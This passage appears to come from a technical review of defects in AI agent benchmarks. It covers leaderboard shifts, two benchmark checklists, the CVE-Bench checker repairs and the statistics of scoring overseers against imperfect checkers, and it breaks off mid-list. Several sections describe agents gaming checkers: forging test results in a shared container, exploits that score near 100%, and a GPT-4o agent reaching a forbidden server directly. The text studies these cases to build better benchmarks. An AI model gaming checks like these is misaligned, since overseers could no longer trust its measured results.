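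A high correlation across agents of very different ability can still hide swaps between agents a point or two apart.

Removing suspect tasks changed scores more than repairing them did. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks their auditor had flagged after reading both the task files and the agents' trajectories. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, apparently in percentage points, since the underlying figures measure the change in points. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified went from 79.2% to 90.8%.

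Simple arithmetic shows what such a rise can mean. Let *f* be the share of tasks removed, *c* the agent's score on the tasks that remain and *g* its score on the removed ones. Then

rise in score = *f*(*c* − *g*)

The worse agents did on the removed tasks, the more the average score rises, whether those tasks were unfair or just difficult. So a rise of nearly ten points shows that the auditor flagged tasks that agents often fail, but evidence that the tasks are faulty has to come from elsewhere, such as the human reviews of the auditor's findings.

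Repairing faulty tasks provides better evidence than removing them, because the tasks stay in the benchmark. The score of Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 82.2% to 90.8% when Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, but only to 83.4% when the makers repaired the benchmark. The repaired tasks and the flagged tasks only partly overlap, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, they suggest that this agent failed many of the flagged tasks for reasons that the repairs did not fix.

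When the flagged tasks were excluded, the top three places on SWE-bench Verified didn't change, but other agents moved by up to eight places. An agent from EPAM running on Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 5th to 13th, and one from Sonar running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 15th to 7th. On the full benchmark, EPAM's agent had passed 384 tasks and Sonar's 374. On the unflagged tasks, Sonar's agent was ahead by half a percentage point, or about two tasks, so EPAM's agent must have passed about twelve more of the flagged tasks than Sonar's.

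If the flagged tasks are unfair, those twelve passes may reflect memory or lucky guesses, and the new ranking is better. If the tasks are hard but fair, EPAM's agent loses credit it deserved for solving them. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

The order of agents also depends on how strict the filter is. The agent Warp rises from 11th to 4th place if the filter removes tasks with major or minor issues, but falls to 15th if it removes only those with major issues. On Terminal-Bench 2, the broader filter moves some agents by seven places, while Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 stays first under both filters. Many agents are close together, so a rank in the middle of either leaderboard is hard to interpret without knowing which filter was used.

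### Scores that mix versions or subsets

Even after a careful revision, reports can mistakenly compare scores from different versions of a benchmark. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-6 Astra scores 87.4% with Codex CLI, which is 5.2 points higher than GPT-5.5's 82.2% on version 2.0. When both models are scored on version 2.1, the difference is 4.0 points. Mixing versions overstates the improvement by only 1.2 points here, but the error would be about 12 points if the older score came from Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

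A human baseline from the original release may not be comparable with agent scores on a revised one. XLANG Lab wrote that the best agent on OSWorld-Verified, at 60.76%, had reached 84.4% of human capability. That calculation uses the human score of about 72% from the original study. The repairs were meant to stop the checkers from rejecting valid work, and people may have lost points to the same faults. If people scored 80% on the revised release, the agent would be at 76% of human performance.

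OSWorld-Verified is also an in-place upgrade, so its tasks and checkers replaced the old ones at the same web address. An "OSWorld" score published without a date or version may therefore refer to either release. According to XLANG Lab, some users had also privately modified tasks to achieve higher scores, which made published results "increasingly opaque and incomparable". The lab responded by adding a leaderboard section for agents that its staff have run or whose trajectories a trusted institution has shared.

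Small differences in the task set are easy to miss when the benchmark's name stays the same. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI runs 484 of them and CAISI's analysis covered 498. An agent that passes 400 of the 500 scores 80.0%. With the same results, its score on Epoch AI's subset could range from 79.3%, if it passed all 16 omitted tasks, to 82.6%, if it failed them all. That range of more than three points is wider than the gap between many neighbouring agents on the leaderboard.

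## Checklists for building and reviewing agent benchmarks

A checklist is meant to help designers find faults before they release a benchmark, rather than repair them in a revised release after people have relied on its scores. It is also meant to help outsiders judge a benchmark without auditing every task. Zhu and colleagues released the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers both task validity and outcome validity, in July 2025 and later presented it at NeurIPS.

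### Sources and contents of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues gathered 78 benchmarks: those that eight large AI developers had used to present new models between January 2024 and March 2025, plus award winners from academic conferences. Many of these consist of plain questions or short programming exercises. They kept 17 that require an agent to reason or act over several steps. They collected good practices and known faults from these, then added advice from fields such as software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks.

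UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 43 items in three parts. Ten concern task validity (T), 20 concern outcome validity (O) and 13 concern what the benchmark's makers report (R). The table lists twelve of them in simpler words, each with a defect from earlier sections that it covers.

| Item | Requirement | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| T.3 | The evaluation stops or handles the error if an outside service fails | A search engine returned errors to agents in AssistantBench |
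| T.5 | The agent cannot reach the correct answers | SWE-bench Pro's git history contained future fixes |
| T.6 | The setup does not change over time | OSWorld tasks broke when live websites changed |
| T.8 | Someone has verified that each task can be solved | OSWorld's virtual machine had no battery data to report |
| O.a.2 | Text matching tolerates extra words | WebArena rejected a full sentence that named the right park |
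| O.b.2 | An agent cannot pass by listing every possible answer | τ-bench accepted a copy of the whole database on some tasks |
| O.c.1 | The makers have evidence that the LLM judge is accurate and consistent | MCP-Atlas's judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 repeated answers |
| O.d.2 | The makers measure the quality of tests, for example by how much code they run | SWE-bench Verified's tests left some lines of code unreached |
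| O.e.2 | Random inputs cover all relevant variations | KernelBench never varied the shape of its inputs |
| O.g.1 | The stored end state allows for every successful outcome | τ²-bench failed a better flight booking than the expected one |
| O.g.2 | The checker also examines what the agent should have left alone | An OSWorld agent could delete every site's cookies and still pass |
| R.13 | The makers report the score of a trivial agent | An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks |

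Benchmark makers answer only the outcome items that apply to their type of checker. Groups a and b cover text matching, c covers LLM judges, d to f cover tests of code, g covers comparisons of end states, h covers answers extracted from longer output, and i covers numerical measures of quality.

Item T.9 requires an *oracle solver*, a program that solves every task automatically. Like the scripted experts in the robot benchmarks, it shows only that the checker accepts one correct solution. Zhu and colleagues counted the human fixes as SWE-bench Verified's oracle solver. Those fixes pass even when the tests require a function name that isn't in the task description.

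The list has no specific item on whether tests of code accept other valid solutions. Item O.g.1 covers this for end states, and another item requires benchmark makers to state the expected answer format. For code, O.d.1 only requires in general terms that someone verify the tests "for correctness and quality". Someone filling in the list can therefore easily overlook tests that reject valid solutions, the fault that OpenAI's reviewers found most often in SWE-bench Verified.

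### Scores of ten benchmarks

The table shows the results from *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, in which Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the list to ten of the 17 benchmarks. A benchmark's score for each of the list's three parts is the percentage of applicable items it met, and its overall score is the average of those three scores. MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions, GAIA consists of questions that require research and tools, and BIRD requires database queries in SQL.

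| Benchmark | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 90 | 100 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA | 60 | 100 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench | 100 | 50 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld | 80 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer | 80 | 50 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 50 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| BIRD | 60 | 50 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | 40 | 50 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
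| KernelBench | 80 | 0 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

Of the ten benchmarks, seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. Missing any item, however minor, counted as falling short. MLE-bench is among the seven with task flaws only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. τ-bench is not among them, although Zhu and colleagues use it elsewhere in the paper as an example of broken task validity.

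Faults in these ten benchmarks also helped to produce the list. Item O.b.2, for example, comes from problems in τ-bench and WebArena, and both benchmarks then failed it. The scores therefore don't measure how well the list would detect faults in a benchmark that the list's makers had never seen.

On reporting, only MLE-bench gave a measure of statistical significance. Only GAIA received the point for reporting a trivial agent's results, because it reported how well a search engine did. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the work, states that eight of the ten benchmarks fail to disclose known issues. This claim goes further than the item scores, in which six benchmarks received the point for discussing how flaws might affect results. The figure may come from the eight that lacked guidance on how to interpret scores in light of the flaws.

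### A model report with a doubtful correction

To illustrate good reporting, Zhu and colleagues wrote an example report for BIRD. They drew on an outside review that found 11.65% of the reference queries to be wrong. Their estimate of an agent's true score is

corrected score = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*s*

where *e* is the share of wrong reference queries and *s* is the measured score. For the top agent, *s* is 74.9% and the corrected score is 69.1%, with a 95% interval of 66.8% to 71.4%.

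The formula assumes that every verdict based on a wrong reference is wrong, and that wrong references are equally common among an agent's passes and failures. It therefore turns 8.7 points of the top agent's passes into failures and 2.9 points of its failures into passes.

For weak agents, this correction gives implausible results. It raises the score of the model T5-Base from 6.3% to 16.5%, which would require the model to have written correct queries for 94% of the tasks with wrong references.

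A wrong reference seems more likely to cause a false fail than a false pass, because a wrong query passes only if it happens to return the same wrong result as the reference. If all the errors were false fails, *a* in the formula from the first section would be 0 and *b* would be 11.65%. The top agent's true score would then be about 85%, which is higher than its measured score. Item R.9 requires only a quantitative analysis of the flaws, so a report with the doubtful correction would still receive the point.

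### The revision of CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues tested the checklist in practice on one benchmark, CVE-Bench, which some of them had built. The benchmark has agents attack copies of real web applications, and its checker looks for signs that an attack succeeded. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes the changes to the benchmark in more detail.

In *time-based SQL injection*, an attacker inserts a command into a database query to make the database pause if a guess about its contents is right. A slow reply confirms the guess, and many guesses together reveal the data. The old checker counted the attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log.

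But the log records the whole query, including parts the database never runs. Suppose a query asks for users whose name is "jjrH" and for whom a SLEEP command gives a certain result. If no user has that name, the database can skip the second condition. The database doesn't pause and the attacker learns nothing, but the checker records a success. The new checker requires the agent to extract data from a particular column. Zhu and colleagues report that the old checker had overestimated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

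The second fault concerned attacks that trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The old checker recorded a success whenever anything contacted that server. The team became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a fairly complex task in trial runs, and they found that it was contacting the server directly over a shared network. After they restricted the server to requests from the web application, success rates fell by up to 10 points.

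These figures probably don't refer to the whole benchmark. The SLEEP fault affected nine tasks and the server fault three. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks (Bulanek, 2026, *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*), so correcting the verdicts could lower the total score by at most 22.5 points for the SLEEP fault and 7.5 for the server fault. The reported drops are larger, perhaps because they are averages over a subset of tasks or include random variation between runs.

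The team also fixed faults outside the two main cases. In two tasks, the checker had treated a failed login as a success. In another, attackers could open the administrator's page without a password. They also removed a timing problem that could change a verdict depending on whether the web application or the checker started first.

The revision shows that going through the list can lead a team to real defects, but not how much the list contributed, because the team didn't compare it with an ordinary review. CVE-Bench was also one of the sources for the list. The accounts differ on which items helped, with the paper crediting T.9 and O.g.1 and the later post crediting T.10 and O.g.3. In the server case, the decisive step was to look into a success that seemed too easy.

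CVE-Bench may still have other faults. Bulanek, who runs a security-testing company, reports that the checker crashed on several targets and the benchmark recorded those attempts as failed attacks. He noticed because his agent had reported critical weaknesses on those targets. A crash isn't evidence that an attack failed, though an agent's own report is only weak evidence that it worked.

### The Agent-Eval Checklist and other guidance

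Wang, Li and colleagues, who built BenchJack, wrote their Agent-Eval Checklist from the viewpoint of computer security. It has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups:

- keeping the agent and the checker apart (6 questions)
- handling the agent's output safely (4)
- protecting LLM judges from manipulation (5)
- making scoring rules robust (5)
- closing gaps in the evaluation logic (3)
- limiting the agent's permissions (5)
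- attacking the benchmark before release (2)

The two lists can give opposite impressions of the same benchmark. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified the point for T.5 because they judged that the agent couldn't reach the correct answers. The first question in the newer list is whether the checker's code runs outside the agent's container. In SWE-bench Verified it doesn't, so an agent can forge test results without seeing an answer.

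The checklists also treat empty attempts differently. Item R.13 only requires benchmark makers to publish a trivial agent's score. Wang, Li and colleagues consider any task flawed if it gives credit for an empty response. This rule is useful but needs care when the agent should refuse a request. A designer can keep such a task and also require the agent to look up the booking or explain the refusal.

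The newer list mainly addresses false passes. For example, it includes a rule against leaving crashed tasks out of the score, because an agent could benefit from causing a crash. CVE-Bench would satisfy this rule by counting every crash as a failure, even when the checker was at fault. Recording crashes separately and rerunning them would protect against both false passes and false failures. The list has no question on whether a task can be solved or whether its description matches the tests.

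*BetterBench* (2024), by Reuel and colleagues, assessed AI benchmarks in general. Zhu and colleagues drew on it for their requirement to report statistical significance. They note that such earlier work focused mainly on multiple-choice and text-generation tasks, which are simpler to set up and grade than agent tasks.

Government institutes have also influenced this work. Four of the people who wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist were at the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. NIST advises evaluators to share their trajectories, which neither checklist requires.

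### How far a high score can be trusted

An average checklist score can hide a fault that makes a benchmark's results meaningless. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without completing any job, yet the benchmark received 80% for task validity and ranked above SWE-bench Verified overall. SWE-Lancer lost two points for leaving its tests accessible to the agent, only one more than MLE-bench lost for not stating the versions of its tools.

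The items also carry unequal weight, even though each is worth one point, because each part counts for a third of the overall score. Only one outcome item applied to MLE-bench, so that item alone determined a third of its score. If the reviewers had answered it differently, MLE-bench would have scored 60.8 instead of 94.1.

MLE-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified all received the point for T.10, which requires that a benchmark have no weaknesses an agent could exploit to pass. The reviewers could only report that they had found none, and BenchJack's exploits later scored close to 100% on all three.

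A point for human review similarly shows that a review took place, but not how many faults it missed. OSWorld received points because experts had verified that its tasks could be solved and that its checkers accepted all successful outcomes. XLANG Lab later worked through more than 300 reported problems. SWE-bench Verified had passed a screening by 93 developers, and BenchGuard found defects in ScienceAgentBench that nine subject experts had missed.

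The assessments contain mistakes of their own:

- Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified no point for describing steps to find and correct flaws, although OpenAI had created the benchmark through exactly such a process. With that point, its overall score would be 62.8 instead of 60.3, which would move it above SWE-Lancer.
- They gave WebArena the point for testing its LLM judge, but the main text of their paper names the lack of such a test as one of WebArena's faults.
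- They accepted existing human solutions as an oracle solver for SWE-bench Verified but gave BIRD no such point, although BIRD also has a reference query for each task.

These reviewers were outsiders with no reason to favour the benchmarks. Developers who fill in a checklist for their own benchmark have more reason to decide unclear items in its favour, and nobody has to check their answers.

The best argument for checklists is that they expose omissions with little effort. Running an agent that stops immediately takes far less work than having three programmers review every task, and it would have shown before release that such an agent scores 38% on τ-bench. Even a wrong answer on a checklist can be useful if it comes with a reason, because readers can then dispute it. The mistakes above are easy to find because Zhu and colleagues gave a reason for each point they awarded.

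Designers can also avoid the problem of averages by making some checklist items conditions for release. A benchmark that lets agents overwrite its tests should not be released, however well it does on the other items. Items that require a test run, such as submitting an empty attempt at every task, are the most suitable because others can repeat the run, whereas a statement like "The tests have been verified" is much harder to check.

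### Missing evidence on adoption

No study appears to have shown that benchmarks built with either checklist have fewer defects than others. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist's website invites outside assessments, but its results table lists only the ten done by the checklist's own team.

The repair experiments with BenchJack provide some indirect support for the security checklist. The benchmarks that became harder to exploit shared features that the checklist recommends, such as strong isolation and structured handling of the agent's output. However, there were only four such benchmarks, and Wang, Li and colleagues identified the shared features after seeing the results.

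Newer benchmarks still have the old faults. FrontierSWE and SkillsBench both date from 2026, after the first checklist was public, yet in each the agent and the checker shared an environment, and BenchJack's exploits scored close to 100% on both. The designers may never have used the checklist, so this doesn't show that it fails when followed. A fair test would give a checklist to some design teams, leave others to their usual review, and have auditors look for defects in the finished benchmarks without knowing which teams used it.

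## How checker error distorts an overseer's measured accuracy

Checker errors can make an overseer's measured accuracy too low or too high when researchers score the overseer against the checker's verdicts, because the score measures how often the two agree. If only the checker is wrong about an episode, the overseer loses credit for a correct judgment. If both are wrong, the overseer gets credit for a mistake.

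### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every verdict is either pass or fail. Let *A* be the overseer's true accuracy, *e* the share of episodes the checker gets wrong, and *c* the share both get wrong. At least one of them is wrong on (1 − *A*) + *e* − *c* of the episodes, because adding their errors counts the shared ones twice. Both are right on the rest, which is *A* − *e* + *c*. They also agree on the share *c* where both are wrong, so

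measured agreement = *A* − *e* + 2*c*

The bias is 2*c* − *e*, which is zero only if the overseer makes exactly half of the checker's errors too.

The table applies this to 200 episodes with *e* = 15%, so the checker is wrong on 30. The 15% rate is close to the share of fail verdicts that Dong and colleagues found wrong, although the rate across all episodes may differ.

| Overseer | Correct judgments | Errors shared with the checker | Agreements | Measured accuracy |
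|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, unrelated errors | 180 | 3 | 156 | 78% |
| 90% accurate, shares half of the checker's errors | 180 | 15 | 180 | 90% |
| 90% accurate, greatest possible overlap | 180 | 20 | 190 | 95% |
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 170 | 85% |
| 80% accurate, shares all of the checker's errors | 160 | 30 | 190 | 95% |

"Unrelated" means that the overseer is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the checker is wrong, so it shares 3 of the checker's 30 errors. The overseer in the last row makes 40 mistakes in 200 judgments, yet its measured accuracy is ten percentage points higher than that of a perfect overseer.

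Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, advises in its 2007 guidance that such studies report "agreement" and avoid the usual terms for accuracy. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that even on more elaborate measures than simple agreement, a classifier no better than a coin toss can get a fairly high score against an imperfect standard.

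### Comparisons between overseers

If the errors are unrelated, *c* is (1 − *A*)*e*, and the formula becomes

measured agreement = *A*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

If a checker mislabels a fraction *e* of episodes at random, the measured accuracy gap between two overseers is 1 − 2*e* times the true gap. With *e* = 15%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. The overseers' ranking stays the same, but an experiment needs about twice as many episodes to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

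Researchers can express the benefit of assistance as the share of the gap to the expert that it closes:

share recovered = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

Unrelated errors don't affect this ratio, because the subtractions cancel the added *e* and the division cancels the factor 1 − 2*e*. In the next table, the unassisted overseer is 70% accurate and the expert is 95% accurate, so assistance that raises accuracy to 80% recovers 40% of the gap.

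| Overseer | True accuracy | Share of the checker's errors also made | Measured accuracy | Measured share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 70% | 30% | 64% | – |
| Expert | 95% | 5% | 81.5% | – |
| Assisted, unrelated errors | 80% | 20% | 71% | 40% |
| Assisted, more shared errors | 80% | 40% | 77% | 74% |
| Assisted, no shared errors | 80% | 0% | 65% | 6% |
| Assisted with no real benefit | 70% | 60% | 73% | 51% |

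The measured benefit of assistance is correct only in the third row. In the fourth, assistance leads the overseer to make some of the same errors as the checker, and the measured benefit is nearly twice the real one. In the fifth, assistance helps the overseer avoid every error the checker makes, but the measured benefit is almost zero. In the last row, assistance only replaces some of the overseer's own mistakes with the checker's, yet it appears to close half the gap.

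The ratio also requires all three scores to come from the same labels. If the researchers took the expert's 95% from a carefully checked set and the other two scores from the checker, the third row would give (71 − 64) / (95 − 64), or 23%.

### False passes and false fails have different effects

A single error rate *e* can be seriously misleading if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts 2,000 tasks and truly completes 5% of them. The checker passes 5% of the failed attempts and rejects 10% of the successful ones.

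| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real failures | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

The checker is wrong on only 5.25% of episodes, but 95 of the 185 recorded successes (51%) are false. The share of recorded successes that are real follows from a standard formula in medical testing, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* also gives. With *p* as the true success rate, *a* as the share of failures the checker passes and *b* as the share of successes it rejects, as in the first section,

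share of recorded successes that are real = *p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

If the agent succeeded on half the tasks, the same checker would produce only about 5% false successes.

The choice of episodes therefore affects the overseer's score. On all 2,000 episodes, a perfect overseer would agree with the checker about 95% of the time. But researchers may prefer a sample with equal numbers of recorded passes and fails, so that an overseer can't score well by rejecting everything. On that sample, the perfect overseer would agree with the checker on 49% of the passes and 99% of the fails, for an overall score of 74%.

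The FDA recommends reporting a test's agreement with the standard separately for positives and negatives. In one of its examples, two tests each agree with the standard on 552 of 572 people, but one detects 98% of the people who are positive by the standard and the other detects only 68%.

Two lenient judges also share more errors than the simple calculation predicts, because their errors are concentrated among the failed attempts. Suppose 100 of 200 attempts are failures, and the checker wrongly passes 30 of these and the overseer 20, with no other mistakes. Even if their errors are unrelated among the failures, the overseer will wrongly pass about 20% of the checker's 30 false passes. That makes 6 shared errors, instead of the 3 expected if errors were independent across all 200 attempts, and raises the overseer's measured accuracy from 78% to 81%.

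Such a checker also distorts the share recovered. It multiplies improvements in judging failures by 1 − 2*a*, or 0.4, but leaves improvements in judging successes unchanged. The share is then reliable only if assistance and expertise improve the two kinds of judgment in the same proportion.

### Correcting a success rate

If researchers know *a* and *b*, they can work back from the measured success rate to the true one:

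true success rate = (measured rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), they showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. In the example above, the measured rate is 9.25%, so the corrected rate is (9.25 − 5) / 0.85 = 5%.

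The estimated true rate is only as accurate as the checker error rates used to calculate it. If the checker passes 3% of failures, the same measured rate implies a true rate of 7.2%, and if it passes 7%, the true rate is 2.7%. Assuming it passes 10% gives a true rate of −0.9%, which is impossible, so the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show how much uncertainty correcting for misclassification can add. In a study of pregnant participants in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive (5.3%). The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to above 9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the test's false-positive rate, which is based on just 32 people without HIV.

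LLM judges raise the same issue. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a judge accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, the raw score is too high when the true rate of right answers is below *a* / (*a* + *b*) and too low when it is above. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the turning point is 75%.

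In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of reviews of scientific papers made similar criticisms. The model had an *a* of 3.2% and a *b* of 12.9%, which puts the turning point at about 20%. The raw rate for pairs of AI reviews was also around 20%, so the correction changed it by less than a percentage point. For pairs that included a human review, the raw rates were only 5% to 8%. The formula corrects a raw rate of 6% to 3.3%, just over half the raw figure.

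Lee and colleagues also show how best to divide a limited number of human labels between correct and incorrect answers. They start with a small pilot sample, such as ten of each, and use the judge's error rates on it to allocate the remaining labels. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, most labels should go to failed attempts, because an error in *a* affects the result far more than an equal error in *b*.

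Corrected scores can still rank two models wrongly if the judge treats them differently. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to judge Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
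| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge accepted Gemma's correct answers only 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen. The correction divides by this difference (1 − *a* − *b*), so a small difference magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using the same error rates for both models gave a worse result than no correction. Using separate rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful.

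PPI++ starts from the success rate in a human-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. Here PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead, and the confidence interval excluded the true lead. On mathematics questions, where the judge was better and the models were almost equal, the estimate was within about a point of the true difference.

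For agent benchmarks, this means that auditors can't safely measure a checker's error rates on one agent and apply them to another.

### Correcting an overseer's score

Researchers can also correct an overseer's measured accuracy if the errors are unrelated and they know *e*:

*A* = (measured agreement − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

With *e* = 15%, the correction turns a measured 78% into 90%, which is right for the first overseer in the opening table. If an equally accurate overseer makes 9 of the checker's 30 errors instead of 3, its measured accuracy is 84%. The correction turns that into 98.6%, which is plausible but almost nine points too high. If it shares 15 errors, the corrected accuracy is 107%, an impossible value that at least makes the problem easy to notice.

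Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found seven methods for correcting a medical test's measured accuracy when the reference standard has known error rates. Simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* show that such corrections perform poorly when the test and the standard make related errors. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% when its misses correlate moderately with those of the standard.

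Even without any assumption about shared errors, *e* limits the possible values of *A*. If *e* is 15%, an overseer with a measured score of 84% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 69% to 99%. For a score of 95%, the range is only 80% to 90%. True accuracy can't be higher because an overseer who agrees that often with a checker that is wrong 15% of the time must share many of its errors.

### Estimates without a trusted answer

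Sometimes researchers know neither the true outcomes nor the checker's error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that researchers can still estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by applying both to two groups with different rates of disease.

For an agent benchmark, the two tests could be the checker and the overseer, and the groups could be easy and hard tasks. Each episode has one of four outcomes: both tests pass it, only the checker does, only the overseer does, or neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: a success rate for each group, and a false-pass rate and a false-fail rate for each test. Researchers can therefore solve for all six if they also assume that the checker does better than chance. Without that assumption,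 a second solution with success and failure swapped fits equally well.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

The method relies on three assumptions, each of which could fail for agent benchmarks:

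- **The groups have different success rates.** Researchers can choose tasks to ensure this, but they can't always predict the rates. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a team planned to compare slaughtered and live animals but found similar infection rates in both, so it combined them.
- **Each judge has the same error rates in both groups.** A checker may reject more correct solutions on hard tasks if those tasks allow more unusual approaches.
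- **The judges' errors are unrelated once the true outcome is known.** Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests with different foundations, such as an X-ray and a blood test. An overseer and a checker that both rely on the agent's final message are less separate.

The third assumption can fail without showing in the data. Suppose the checker and the overseer misjudge the same 10% of successes and the same 10% of failures. They never disagree, so the calculation gives both an error rate of zero. If the agent truly succeeds on 20% of the tasks in one group, the estimated success rate for that group is 26%. The model still fits perfectly, because it has six unknowns to match six numbers, which leaves no data to test the assumption.

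Adding more judges doesn't reliably reveal which ones make related errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same cases, and fitted a model that assumed unrelated errors. The model typically overestimated the share of cases that the two related tests detect, with a median bias of 9 points. Standard checks identified the related pair only 10% to 12% of the time, but wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests 50% to 65% of the time.

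Researchers can account for related errors in their statistical model, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different accuracy estimates. It recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions. Four LLM judges therefore can't replace a trusted answer unless researchers have good grounds for their assumptions about how the judges' errors are related.

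### Re-checking only the disagreements

Auditors can save expert time by having experts review only the episodes on which the overseer and the checker disagree, then correcting those labels and scoring the overseer again. In medical testing this is called *discrepant resolution*, and the FDA advises against using it to estimate accuracy, even when the expert is always right.

The review corrects every episode that only the checker got wrong, but it never reaches those that both got wrong. The overseer keeps the credit for these shared mistakes, so the new score is

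score after review = *A* + *c*

In an FDA example with 220 patients, a new test is right about 212 (96.4%), and the imperfect standard it is compared against is wrong about 15. The two agree on 211 patients, with both right about 204 and both wrong about 7. After an expert resolves the 9 disagreements, the new test appears to be right about 219 patients (99.5%).

The review leaves little error in the measured accuracy if the overseer and checker share few mistakes. For the overseer in the opening table, which is 90% accurate and makes errors unrelated to the checker's, the review raises measured accuracy from 78% to 91.5%. If the overseer shares half of the checker's errors, measured accuracy is correct at 90% before the review but rises to 97.5% after it. With the greatest possible overlap, measured accuracy after the review is 100%.

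The remedy is to also review a random sample of the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops a statistical method for this design that doesn't assume the errors are unrelated. In the case with half the errors shared, the overseer and the checker agree on 180 of 200 episodes and are both wrong on 15 of them. If an expert reviews 60 of the 180 at random, about 5 should turn out to be shared errors. Scaling up to all 180 gives an estimate of 15 shared errors, which lowers the score from 97.5% to the correct 90%. But with only 5 errors in the sample, the true accuracy could be from roughly 81% to 94%.

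If the aim is only to compare two overseers, it is enough to review the episodes on which they disagree with each other. When they give the same verdict, both are right or both are wrong, so the episode doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 200 episodes, and a reliable expert finds the first right on 20 and the second right on 10. The first is then 5 percentage points more accurate on those 200 episodes, whatever the checker's verdicts were. The same method gives the share of the accuracy gap between the unassisted overseer and the comparison expert that assistance recovers, provided that every episode on which those two and the assisted overseer do not all agree is reviewed.

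## Errors that checkers and overseers share

How much checker error distorts an overseer's measured accuracy depends on how often both are wrong about the same episode. They can share an error because both rely on the same false evidence, because neither was given some requirement, because both are language models with similar training, or because the overseer has seen the checker's verdict. Researchers have measured shared errors between models many times, mostly on test questions. No published study appears to have measured how often a checker and human overseers are wrong about the same agent episodes.

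### A log that reports changes that never happened

MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated system of patient records. Half of its 300 tasks ask the agent to look something up, and the other half ask it to change a record. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, traced what happens when an agent tries to make such a change, for example to record a blood pressure:

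1. The agent sends a request containing the new reading.
2. The benchmark's software checks only that the request is in a readable format.
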